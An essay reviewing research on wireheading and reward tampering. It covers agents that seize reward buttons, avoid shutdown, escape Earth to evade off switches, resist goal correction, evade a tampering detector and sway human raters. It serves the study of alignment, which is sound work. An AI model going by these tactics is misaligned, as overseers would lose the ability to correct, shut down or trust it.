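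Clark discusses Gallow's objection that we shouldn't give better than even odds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would act to promote its own survival. The objection has less force here because the reward agent's goal isn't random. The agent can't receive future rewards unless something is still running to receive them.

An agent could reduce *v* by behaving so well that nobody wants to intervene, making itself indispensable, influencing the people who hold the off switch, or removing them. Removing people would also cut off what they supply, such as electricity and spare parts. An agent that still depends on people for these might therefore prefer to let them keep the switch and manage them so that they never choose to use it. Clark presents this as an incentive and doesn't predict which option an agent would take.

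His analysis also suggests when the incentive might disappear. If an intervention would reduce the agent's reward by 900 and has a 10% chance of happening, eliminating the risk raises expected reward by 90. Once the chance is down to 0.1%, eliminating it adds only 0.9, so a measure that reduces reward by 5 is no longer worthwhile. This counts against the idea that the agent would fortify itself without limit. But effort alone doesn't reduce a wireheading agent's reward, which stays at 1 however hard it works, so only the risks it takes and the resources it uses up could make it stop.

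### Leaving Earth

In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) makes the most detailed case for withdrawal. He starts from a model by Saklakov in which people may shut an agent down at any step, and the agent can accept a one-time loss to fight them and remove that risk. Potapov objects that the model leaves out a third option, in which the agent could cooperate while it builds an industrial base elsewhere and gradually depend less on anything people control.

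Machines don't need a habitable planet. Potapov uses Mars as an example of a site for the base because it plausibly offers carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, metals and nuclear fuel. For a long time the base would have to import precision parts from Earth, so a war would cut off supplies when the agent needed them most. He thinks the project might take from several decades to a century.

His argument is qualitative, but the earlier example shows how the option could matter. An agent facing a 0.1% risk of shutdown at each of the 1,000 steps expects a reward of 632. Removing the risk immediately would bring 1,000, so the agent gains from a fight that reduces its reward by less than 368. If it could instead cooperate for 200 steps and then leave, escaping the risk entirely, it would expect about 836. A fight would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the agent's reward by less than 164.

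Potapov doesn't claim that such an agent would be benevolent or would stop tampering with its reward. He notes that long missions need looser supervision, which could make control of the reward channel an even more important problem. People would also have to keep cooperating, though neither side could easily prove its intentions to the other.

He expects the agent to have less reason for conflict after it leaves Earth, because it will no longer depend on the planet or be within easy reach of an off switch. However, people on Earth could still build a second agent that could attack the first. Distance also protects the agent from retaliation, which makes a first strike less dangerous for it. Because the agent has a million steps ahead of it, even a small threat could justify striking first. The move to space is therefore a good reason to expect less conflict early on, but a weaker reason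 to expect peace afterwards.

### Harm from an agent that has stopped working

A wireheading agent can harm people before and after it starts pressing its reward button. It first has to win control of the button, and in Armstrong's example the shopkeeper is already dead when L starts operating the heart machine. The agent can also leave defences behind. A fence that electrocutes anyone who approaches the button will keep working even if the agent then shrinks to a simple loop.

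An indifferent agent can still harm people. If all its actions bring the same reward, it has no more reason to park the vans than to drive them through a crowd, and its choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which its actions are listed. Parking the vans could also do harm, because people may have relied on the deliveries for years and the undelivered parcels could include food and medicine.

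## Agents that judge the future by their present goals

An agent that maximises reward seizes the button because it values each possible future by the reward it would receive there. The first remedy is to make the agent judge those futures, including the ones in which it tampers, by the goal it has now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference transcript, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in a register, a small area of its memory. If the robot's goal is to maximise this number, it can stop playing and increase the number directly. But a robot whose goal is to win games can predict that it would win fewer if it were busy changing its register, so it has no reason to start.

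### Why an agent might protect its goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and guard the systems that measure their utility against corruption. Changing an agent's goal changes everything it does afterwards. If a book-loving agent let an arsonist give it the goal of burning books, it would go on to destroy what it now values. Judged by its present goal, accepting the change would be one of the worst things it could do.

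Omohundro allows three exceptions, in which an agent changes its goal because the change serves the goal it already has. An agent's goal might refer to how the goal itself is stored, for example if the goal is to maximise the time during which the utility function in the agent's memory has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge even when revenge harms it, and show this to its rivals, who would then be less likely to attack. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting.

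Designers could instead try to stop the agent from modifying its goal. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts how Douglas Lenat did this with Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that searched for new discoveries and could rewrite its own rules of judgement. Eurisko sometimes shut itself down overnight because it had begun to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Lenat solved the problem by separating the code that scored Eurisko's results from the code it could modify. Yampolskiy expects such barriers to work for weak systems, but thinks a superintelligent one would break through them or get someone else to do it. A more durable solution would be an agent with nothing to gain from changing its goal.

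Yampolskiy doubts that rationality is enough to make an agent judge the future by its present goals. Suppose an agent can predict the consequences of changing its reward function with 99% accuracy, so that one decision in a hundred is wrong. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

This follows only if the agent keeps making risky changes. If each change had a 1% chance of disaster, the agent would have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 changes and about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. But an agent that knows how often it is wrong can refuse most risky changes. Becoming 0.5% more productive isn't worth a 1% chance of losing everything it values. It could also leave its goal alone and improve only its other code. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger against an agent that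 has to rewrite itself constantly to keep up with rivals, or whose goal might shift as a side effect of learning.

He also suggests that an agent that understands its own design could decide that its "overall meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and switch to an easier goal. Whether it would switch depends on how it calculates the value of a new goal.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

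Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three such calculations. In their model, each action includes an ordinary move and a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can install any available function at any time. Its value for an action is one of the following:

$$\begin{aligned}
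\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\,\right]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t}(h) + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h)\,\right]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t}(h) + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\,\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Here *u<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's present utility function and *u<sub>t+1</sub>* is the one it installs. 𝔼 is the average over what the agent may observe next, and *h* is the history up to and including that observation. *V* is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way, and γ reduces the weight of later steps. The agent follows policy *π* now and would follow *π<sub>t+1</sub>* after the change.

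A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges every step by its present utility function but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how a new one would change its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the discount factor γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Good play averages 0.6 per step, which is worth 6. After the change, the agent would play carelessly and average only 0.1 per step by its original function, which is worth 1.

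| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of installing "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent resembles Eurisko. At worst, according to Everitt and colleagues, it ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, though it might also stop caring whether people shut it down. The ignorant agent can ruin its own code by accident because it sees no harm in doing so. An agent is typically ignorant if its design places it outside its world, as AIXI's definition does.

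Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with a best policy for its goal, it will make only changes to itself that leave its actual behaviour just as good by that goal. Hibbard had earlier proved only that some best policy never modifies itself. The newer result covers every best policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. It also doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still make its code faster.

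The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which Yampolskiy doubts. But it does answer his point about the meta-goal. A hedonistic agent aims to fulfill goals in general, whereas a realistic agent places no value on fulfilling a goal it doesn't have yet.

The theorem doesn't protect the reward channel. If the warehouse agent's present goal is to receive a high reward, a realistic version won't exchange this goal for another, but it will still seize the button because that serves the goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their chess agent might also alter the chessboard program so that it reports a high reward without a win. Judging the future by a present goal therefore prevents wireheading only if the goal is about something other than the reward signal.

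### Goals about histories

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* proposes an agent called an observation-utility maximiser. In AIXI's equation, the bracket that adds up rewards is replaced by a function *U*, which assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations:

$$[\,r_k + \dots + r_m\,] \quad \longrightarrow \quad U(a_1 o_1 \dots a_m o_m)$$

The designers write the function *U*, so the agent doesn't need anyone to send it a reward. It chooses the action with the highest expected *U*, and it uses its current *U* even to judge actions that would change *U*.

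Since the history includes the agent's actions, *U* can depend on whether the agent used the delusion box. Suppose two histories end with the same camera images of 20 delivered parcels, but in one the agent programmed the box to produce the images. *U* can assign 0 to that history and 20 to the other. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey argues that evidence of tampering will appear in the history, and that a properly designed *U* will then treat the observations as unreliable.

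*U* is difficult to design properly. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose fixed goal depends only on observations, would give both histories the same score. A function that includes actions can do better, but its designers have to recognise every form of tampering. For example, the agent could fake its observations without touching the box by persuading a technician to point the camera at a photograph of delivered parcels.

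Dewey also showed that any agent can be described as an observation-utility maximiser. The utility function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this utility by behaving as it already does. Everitt and colleagues use a similar construction.

This description doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does, because we need the agent's own rule for choosing actions to calculate the utility. But it does show that being a utility maximiser doesn't protect an agent from wireheading, since AIXI and every other wireheading agent can be described as one. It also narrows Omohundro's claim. Eurisko was maximising utility in this sense even when it rewrote its own standards, so the argument for protecting a goal works only for agents that actually predict outcomes and use a goal to choose between them.

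### Goals about the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from his own experience. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film, the pictures on the screen don't change what he believes about the dogs. He proposes that an agent should likewise learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model:

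$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The model *q* is the most probable explanation of the agent's history *h*, and each *z* is one way the model's hidden states might have developed. If the warehouse agent's model gives a 90% probability that a parcel arrived, and an arrival is worth 1, the agent's utility is 0.9. A fake image adds no utility if the model explains it as the result of the agent's own tampering.

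In Hibbard's worked example, the world has three true-or-false variables. They follow a fixed pattern, except that one has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value at each step. The agent sees displays of two variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both displays, which gives it a delusion box.

The agent leaves the box alone because overwriting the displays would make its guesses less accurate. While it watches the real displays, it can guess perfectly, since the hidden variable always takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier. If it overwrites the displays, it no longer notices when the pattern goes wrong. Its guesses would be right only about 72% of the time after 70 steps, and barely better than a coin toss after 350.

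Hibbard offers two examples of this kind, not a general proof. The random errors are also essential. If the world were fully predictable, an agent that had learned its pattern would gain nothing by continuing to look, so it would have no particular reason to avoid the box. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard adds that his examples don't contradict Ring and Orseau's results, because the deluded agents in those results calculate utility from observations alone.

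The designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can only give the agent a description, which it must then match to something in the model. In the worked example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because there is exactly one such variable. A goal such as keeping John Smith healthy would require the agent to recognise both the man and his health. Hibbard says the agent may fail or keep searching if it finds no match.

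A wrong match could do more damage. "Delivered parcels" might match parcels on doorsteps or entries in the scanner's database. These two readings of the designers' description correspond to Cohen's distal and proximal hypotheses. An agent that matched the phrase to database entries could fake them even if it knew the parcels were still in the warehouse. Designers who can understand the model could check the match before letting the agent act.

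They might have to repeat the check as the agent learns. Yampolskiy lists the danger of an "ontological crisis", in which the agent revises its basic picture of the world and its goal no longer fits that picture. For example, the agent could replace a model that has an entry for each parcel with one that only tracks changes in weight across a network of vehicles and buildings. It would then need a way to identify the parcels in the new model.

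### Rocks and diamonds

In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to agents whose reward function is a program that people may want to correct. The agent scores each future it predicts with its present reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. They call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation.

Causal influence diagrams help identify which incentives remain. A square stands for a decision, a circle for something that happens, and a diamond for what the agent maximises. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. Without such a path, making the agent more capable won't create the incentive. A path shows only that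 the incentive might exist.

For a standard reinforcement learning agent, one path runs from its action through the state of the world to its reward. Another runs through the reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{diamonds in the goal area} + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times \text{rocks in the goal area}$$

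Each θ is either +1 or −1. The people who set the task want diamonds, but the program starts with the values reversed, so it rewards rocks. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip either value itself by standing on a particular tile.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The table shows the reward per step once the agent has finished moving them. The intended reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks.

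| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its present function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles that flip the values | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its present function and ignores possible changes | Lets the user correct it | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

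The agent that plans for changes is the realistic agent described in 2016. It predicts that, if the user corrects it, it will later remove the rocks and bring in the diamond. That would be a loss under its present reward function, so it walks around the user to avoid being corrected.

The agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if it will follow its present function for the rest of the task. It sets off to collect rocks and has no incentive to avoid the user, whose tile is next to its starting point. Once the user corrects the reward values, it replans and collects the diamond. In its diagram, no path leads from its actions through the future reward function to what it is maximising.

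This agent behaves well here partly because of where the user is. It has no reason to seek correction, so if the user were in a far corner, it could go on collecting rocks. Like the ignorant agent in the chess example, it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to guard the reward function against accidents or to let people change it. They cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, naturally plan for changes, while Q-learning may ignore them.

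These conclusions also hold only if the reward function is private, that is, if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If rivals could read the function, the agent might alter it to persuade them that it would cooperate, much as in Shulman's example of a taste for revenge. An agent that plans for changes to the function might also tamper with it if the agent could learn something useful about the world from the user's reaction.

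### Fake diamonds

Protecting the reward function doesn't protect the information it receives. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The reward function is unchanged, but its input is false. Current-RF optimisation doesn't help, because the current function would give the false input a high score.

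In the grid version of this problem, the agent and its reward function see only four nearby tiles. Visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view. The fake diamond moves with the agent, like a small picture taped to its camera lens. A standard agent gets the most reward by filling all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fake diamonds disappear and it sees the real tiles again.

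One remedy is to base reward on the whole history of actions and observations, as Dewey's agent does. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, a reward function exists that rewards only that way of acting. In the grid, it could reward the agent for taking one step up and one to the right, and then stopping. But anyone who knew the solution in that much detail could program the moves directly. A useful reward function has to reward success without the designer specifying the route in advance, and it must still detect faked success.

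The other remedy is Hibbard's, which Everitt and colleagues express in terms of belief states. A belief state is the agent's internal summary of its history, which it uses to predict what it will see next. Because the pictures can disappear, the agent needs to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see once they do. A reward function based on this part of the belief state can reward real diamonds and ignore the fakes.

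If nothing could ever clear the agent's view, the real diamonds might not affect anything it would see. An agent trained only to predict its observations would then have no reason to represent the real diamonds, and a reward function based on its beliefs would have no belief about them to use. Belief-based reward therefore depends on the agent having some way to discover the truth, even if it is currently looking at a fake.

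The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose a model stores 90% confidence that a diamond is real as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may resist improvements to its model. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining belief-based rewards with an agent that ignores future changes to both its model and its reward function. Under what they call reasonable assumptions, this agent has no instrumental goal to tamper. They leave open how to specify a good reward function and turn the design into practical algorithms.

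### Keeping the wrong goal

If the warehouse agent really aims to get parcels delivered, controlling the reward button has no value to it. It would go on delivering parcels even after it became powerful enough to ignore people. But if its designers made a mistake in specifying the goal, it would keep the mistaken goal.

Suppose a realistic agent has 100 steps left and expects a utility of 1 per step by its present, mistaken goal. If people correct the goal, its later behaviour will yield only 0.3 per step by the old goal. The agent counts the correction as a loss of 70, so it would accept any smaller loss to prevent it. A reward maximiser would not object to the same correction if it expected to receive just as much reward afterwards.

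Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop learning if its designers want its goal to change as it learns. It may also remove any exploration they built in, because trying unpromising actions lowers its expected utility. The agent that ignores changes to itself has no incentive to remove its learning or exploration, but it won't protect them from damage either.

An agent with a goal about the world can also have the same reasons to seek power as one that seeks reward. Omohundro expects even a chess robot to resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It could do all this while playing chess honestly. Hibbard replies that it depends on whether such actions would increase the agent's particular utility function. An agent whose utility rises with people's health and well-being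 has no reason to take resources from them if this would make them worse off.

That kind of goal brings back the original problem, because the agent might change people so that they are easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposes judging each future by people's present values. The agent would use a model of each person as she is now to estimate how much she would like a predicted future, so it couldn't raise the score by changing what she will want later. It would also use a fixed list of people, so it would gain nothing by creating new ones who are easily pleased.

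*Value learners & wireheading* describes Dewey's other proposal, the value learner, as an agent that weighs each possible future by the goals it would consider likely if that future came about, rather than by a fixed goal. This lets the agent learn what people want, but it could also give the agent a reason to influence what it learns.

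## Learning human goals from a reward that can be corrupted

An agent that doesn't know what people want can treat reward as evidence about it. If the supervisor presses the button after a day of early deliveries, the warehouse agent concludes that she probably likes early deliveries and makes more of them. The button press has no value to the agent in itself, so the agent has no reason to press the button unless it counts its own press as evidence too. In that case, it could leave the parcels on the floor, press the button, and conclude that she wants them there.

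*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how an agent could make this mistake and how constraining its actions can prevent it.

### A constraint on the evidence

In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state of the world *s*. The supervisor looks at the state and issues an inner reward *ř*, equal to the state's true utility *u\**(*s*). Like the delusion box, a distortion *d<sub>s</sub>* can change this number before it reaches the agent as the observed reward *r*:

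$$\check{r} = u^*(s), \qquad r = d_s(\check{r})$$

The agent sees neither the inner reward nor the true utility function.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, is about what will happen. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the agent will observe the reward *r* in state *s*, taking any tampering into account. The second, *C*, is about what people want. *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the resulting probability that the state deserves the reward *r*. When a reward arrives, the agent rules out every utility function that would have given the state a different value.

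Without a further constraint, this agent is a reward maximiser. Once it observes a reward of 1 in a state, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give that state a value of 1, so it values the state at 1. Its expected utility therefore always equals its expected reward, and it tampers whenever an ordinary reward maximiser would.

Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if the two sets of beliefs agree about every state it might lead to:

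$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

It follows that the agent can't expect an allowed action to shift its beliefs about utility in any particular direction, a condition they adapt from Stuart Armstrong. It can still learn from the reward it receives. In their analogy, you should learn that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you look would break the rule.

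Under the constraint, the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it.

### Losing at chess on purpose

In the simplest example, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it can also alter its reward sensor. It considers two utility functions, both of which give the neutral position a value of 0. One has a probability of 2/3 and gives a lost game −1, while the other has a probability of 1/3 and gives it +1.

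| Action | Rewards the agent expects to observe | Value without the constraint | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or +1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor fixed at +1 | +1 | 1 | No |
| Lose, sensor reversed | +1 (2/3) or −1 (1/3) | 1/3 | No |

The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at +1. A +1 for a lost game fits only the second utility function, so the agent becomes certain that people wanted it to lose. The constraint rules this out because the agent is certain it would receive a +1 but sees only a 1/3 probability that a lost game deserves one. Of the allowed actions, the neutral position has the highest value.

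Everitt and Hutter list reversing the sensor as an allowed action. But in the lost position it fails their own definition, because it would raise the probability of a +1 from 1/3 to 2/3. If the two utility functions were equally likely, reversing the sensor would meet the definition. The agent would gain nothing by doing so, but if it did, it would learn the opposite of what people want.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor: honest, reversed, fixed at −3 or fixed at +3. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at +3. The constrained agent considered ten possible utility functions and chose only among allowed actions. Under most settings, all of those actions left the sensor honest.

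### What the constraint takes for granted

The designers don't have to list the ways an agent could tamper, which is an advantage over writing a utility function that recognises them all. But they need *B* and *C* to agree wherever the sensors are accurate. In the simulation, the agent worked out *C* from two states where the sensors were known to be accurate. If one of those states had contained a faulty sensor, the agent would have treated that sensor's false rewards as normal.

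The proof also assumes that at least one action is allowed and that the sensors are distorted only when the agent chooses this, so a sensor that fails by accident can still mislead the agent. The agent takes one action and gets one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer tasks as an open problem.

Another difficulty is that the list of possible utility functions might include "the sensor reads 1", which is the proximal hypothesis turned into a goal. Every observed reward fits this function, whether or not the agent has tampered, so the constraint can't exclude it. The designers would have to leave such functions out or give them very low probability.

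Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent which maximised its current best guess about utility, and updated that guess after each reward, would have the same reason as the realistic agent to avoid learning.

### Why rewards can't reveal their own errors

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts with rewards that are distorted by accident. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The paper measures an agent's regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the whole situation.

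Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. Both rewards may be correct, or they may be reversed, so that baking is worth 1 and showering 0. The robot will observe the same rewards in either case, however long it experiments. If it spends *x* of 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 100 − *x* in the first case and *x* in the second, so its regret is always at least 50 in one of the two cases.

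Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if no form of corruption is ruled out, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward is reversed but corruption makes the observed rewards the same.

Learning is possible only if something limits the errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) considers random errors that, with probability *p*, reverse all the test scores in a group. On average, this multiplies each learning update by 1 − 2*p*, so when *p* is 30% the updates are 40% as strong but still point in the right direction. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), earlier work by Wang and colleagues showed how to correct rewards using an estimate of how often each value turns into another. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement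 Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows an adversary to choose which human labels to reverse, but gives the learner an upper limit on how many are reversed. The shower error is harder to handle because it always favours the shower, so more experience won't average it out.

An agent can also do badly when only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can move freely between states. In such a world with ten states, an agent can lose 0.9 of a possible reward of 1 per step in the worst case. This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward and, for almost any prior, for one that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. The second agent settles on whichever state its observations favour, which could be a corrupt one.

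Everitt and Hutter's constraint wouldn't solve this problem. It removes the agent's reason to break a sensor but doesn't help the agent identify which sensors are already broken.

The 2017 paper also includes a grid experiment in which one tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while another gave a true reward of 0.9. A standard Q-learning agent ended up with an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward below 0.01. The paper's remedy for agents that learn only from reward is quantilisation, which picks at random among good options instead of always taking the best.

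### Feedback from somewhere else

The house robot could check the reward for standing in the shower by asking a person in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, because the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another.

Suppose the robot knows that at most one of the two rooms corrupts what it observes. If it can only observe each room's reward from inside that room, and sees 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, three possibilities remain. Both rewards could be correct, the kitchen could really be worth 1, or the shower could really be worth 0. If it can observe both rewards from each room, and sees these same two values from both, at least one of the two observations must be correct, so the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1.

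If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2*q* states and taking the majority value. With two corrupt states, five observations are enough, because at least three will be correct. A single observation from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, also works. An agent with such feedback can reduce its average regret to zero in the long run.

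Everitt and colleagues think that stories about what people value, and careful human evaluations that the agent receives in a safe place, could meet these conditions. They are less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent works out what a person wants by watching what she does. Researchers had disagreed about whether such an agent could be misled, since it has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which it is misled. All the evidence about which of two states the person prefers comes from one of them, where the agent always misperceives her action, so it ends up staying in the state she likes less.

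An agent also has to use the extra evidence well. Nik Khah (2026) tested this with language models in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*. A scorekeeper tells the model which of two options pays. After four rounds, the payouts may swap, or the scorekeeper may start reversing every result. The model then gets one independently verified result, which is enough to show whether the scorekeeper is honest. A model with 72 billion parameters caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it called the honest one a liar 38% of the time even when nothing had changed. The models were from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so newer models that can reason first may do better.

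### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already accounts for the action's long-term effects, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest rating now. At each step it draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

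To see why this helps, suppose delivering a parcel deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| What the agent learns from | Average rating for delivering | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of the action it took | 1 | 10 |
| A rating of the separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |
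| The same, but tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 5 |

In the second row, tampering inflates both ratings equally, so delivering is still rated higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that their method learns correctly when tampering adds the same amount to every rating, but they say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails in the third row, and the agent learns to tamper. If the agent tampered less than 10% of the time, however, delivering would still be rated higher. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee of this kind might be provable.

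The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
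|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Approval without decoupling produced much of the improvement, because agents trained with it no longer set up opportunities to tamper later. They still tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

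The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could rate actions they never see carried out. The results are also averages over only two training runs.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later used approval to train language models, again teaching the agent to consider only the rating of its current step. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that almost any program would pass. The approval method avoided this and produced better programs, although they scored lower on the model's own tests. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, since it may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

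### Mistaking means for ends

An agent can misread what people want even if nobody tampers with the reward and every sensor works. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it but eat them for her health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slightly confusing means with ends can have severe effects.

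The three states in their example fit the warehouse well. The agent waits an average of 100 steps for an order, with a reward of 0 per step. It then loads the van for one step, with a reward of −1, and makes the delivery in one step, with a reward of 20. A cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The agent could also keep loading the van forever, for −1 per step.

Now suppose the agent learns a reward of +1 for loading, because people like to see a full van. Under this reward, a complete cycle earns 21 over 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while endless loading earns 1 per step. The agent therefore loads the van forever and never delivers, which earns the lowest possible true reward.

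A common training method can cause this error. People compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward, but they may also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and each clip shows a single step, the learned reward for a state equals its long-term value, apart from a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and long-term value.

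They cite an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It climbed a ladder it needed to reach a key, then stayed on the top rung because the learned reward was high there. They also imagine an AI whose users want it to shut down. If it learns to value steps towards shutdown, it has a reason to stay on and keep repeating them. Their theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and they say their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

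Asking more people wouldn't correct this error, because the agent would misread all of them in the same way. But decoupled approval avoids it in the warehouse example. Once the van is full, a supervisor who looks ahead would rate delivering above loading, and an agent that simply picks the higher-rated action would deliver. The ratings lead to the error only when an agent treats them as rewards to add up over time.

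### Influencing the teacher

Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and gradually changes her preferences to make her easier to satisfy. Decoupled approval removes the reason to put her in a generous mood, since that would raise all her ratings equally. But persuasion usually raises her ratings of particular actions. If the assistant convinces her that flattery is helpful, her rating of flattery rises and little else changes, as in the third row of the table of ratings. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent still has a reason to make a human rater think its current action will turn out well.

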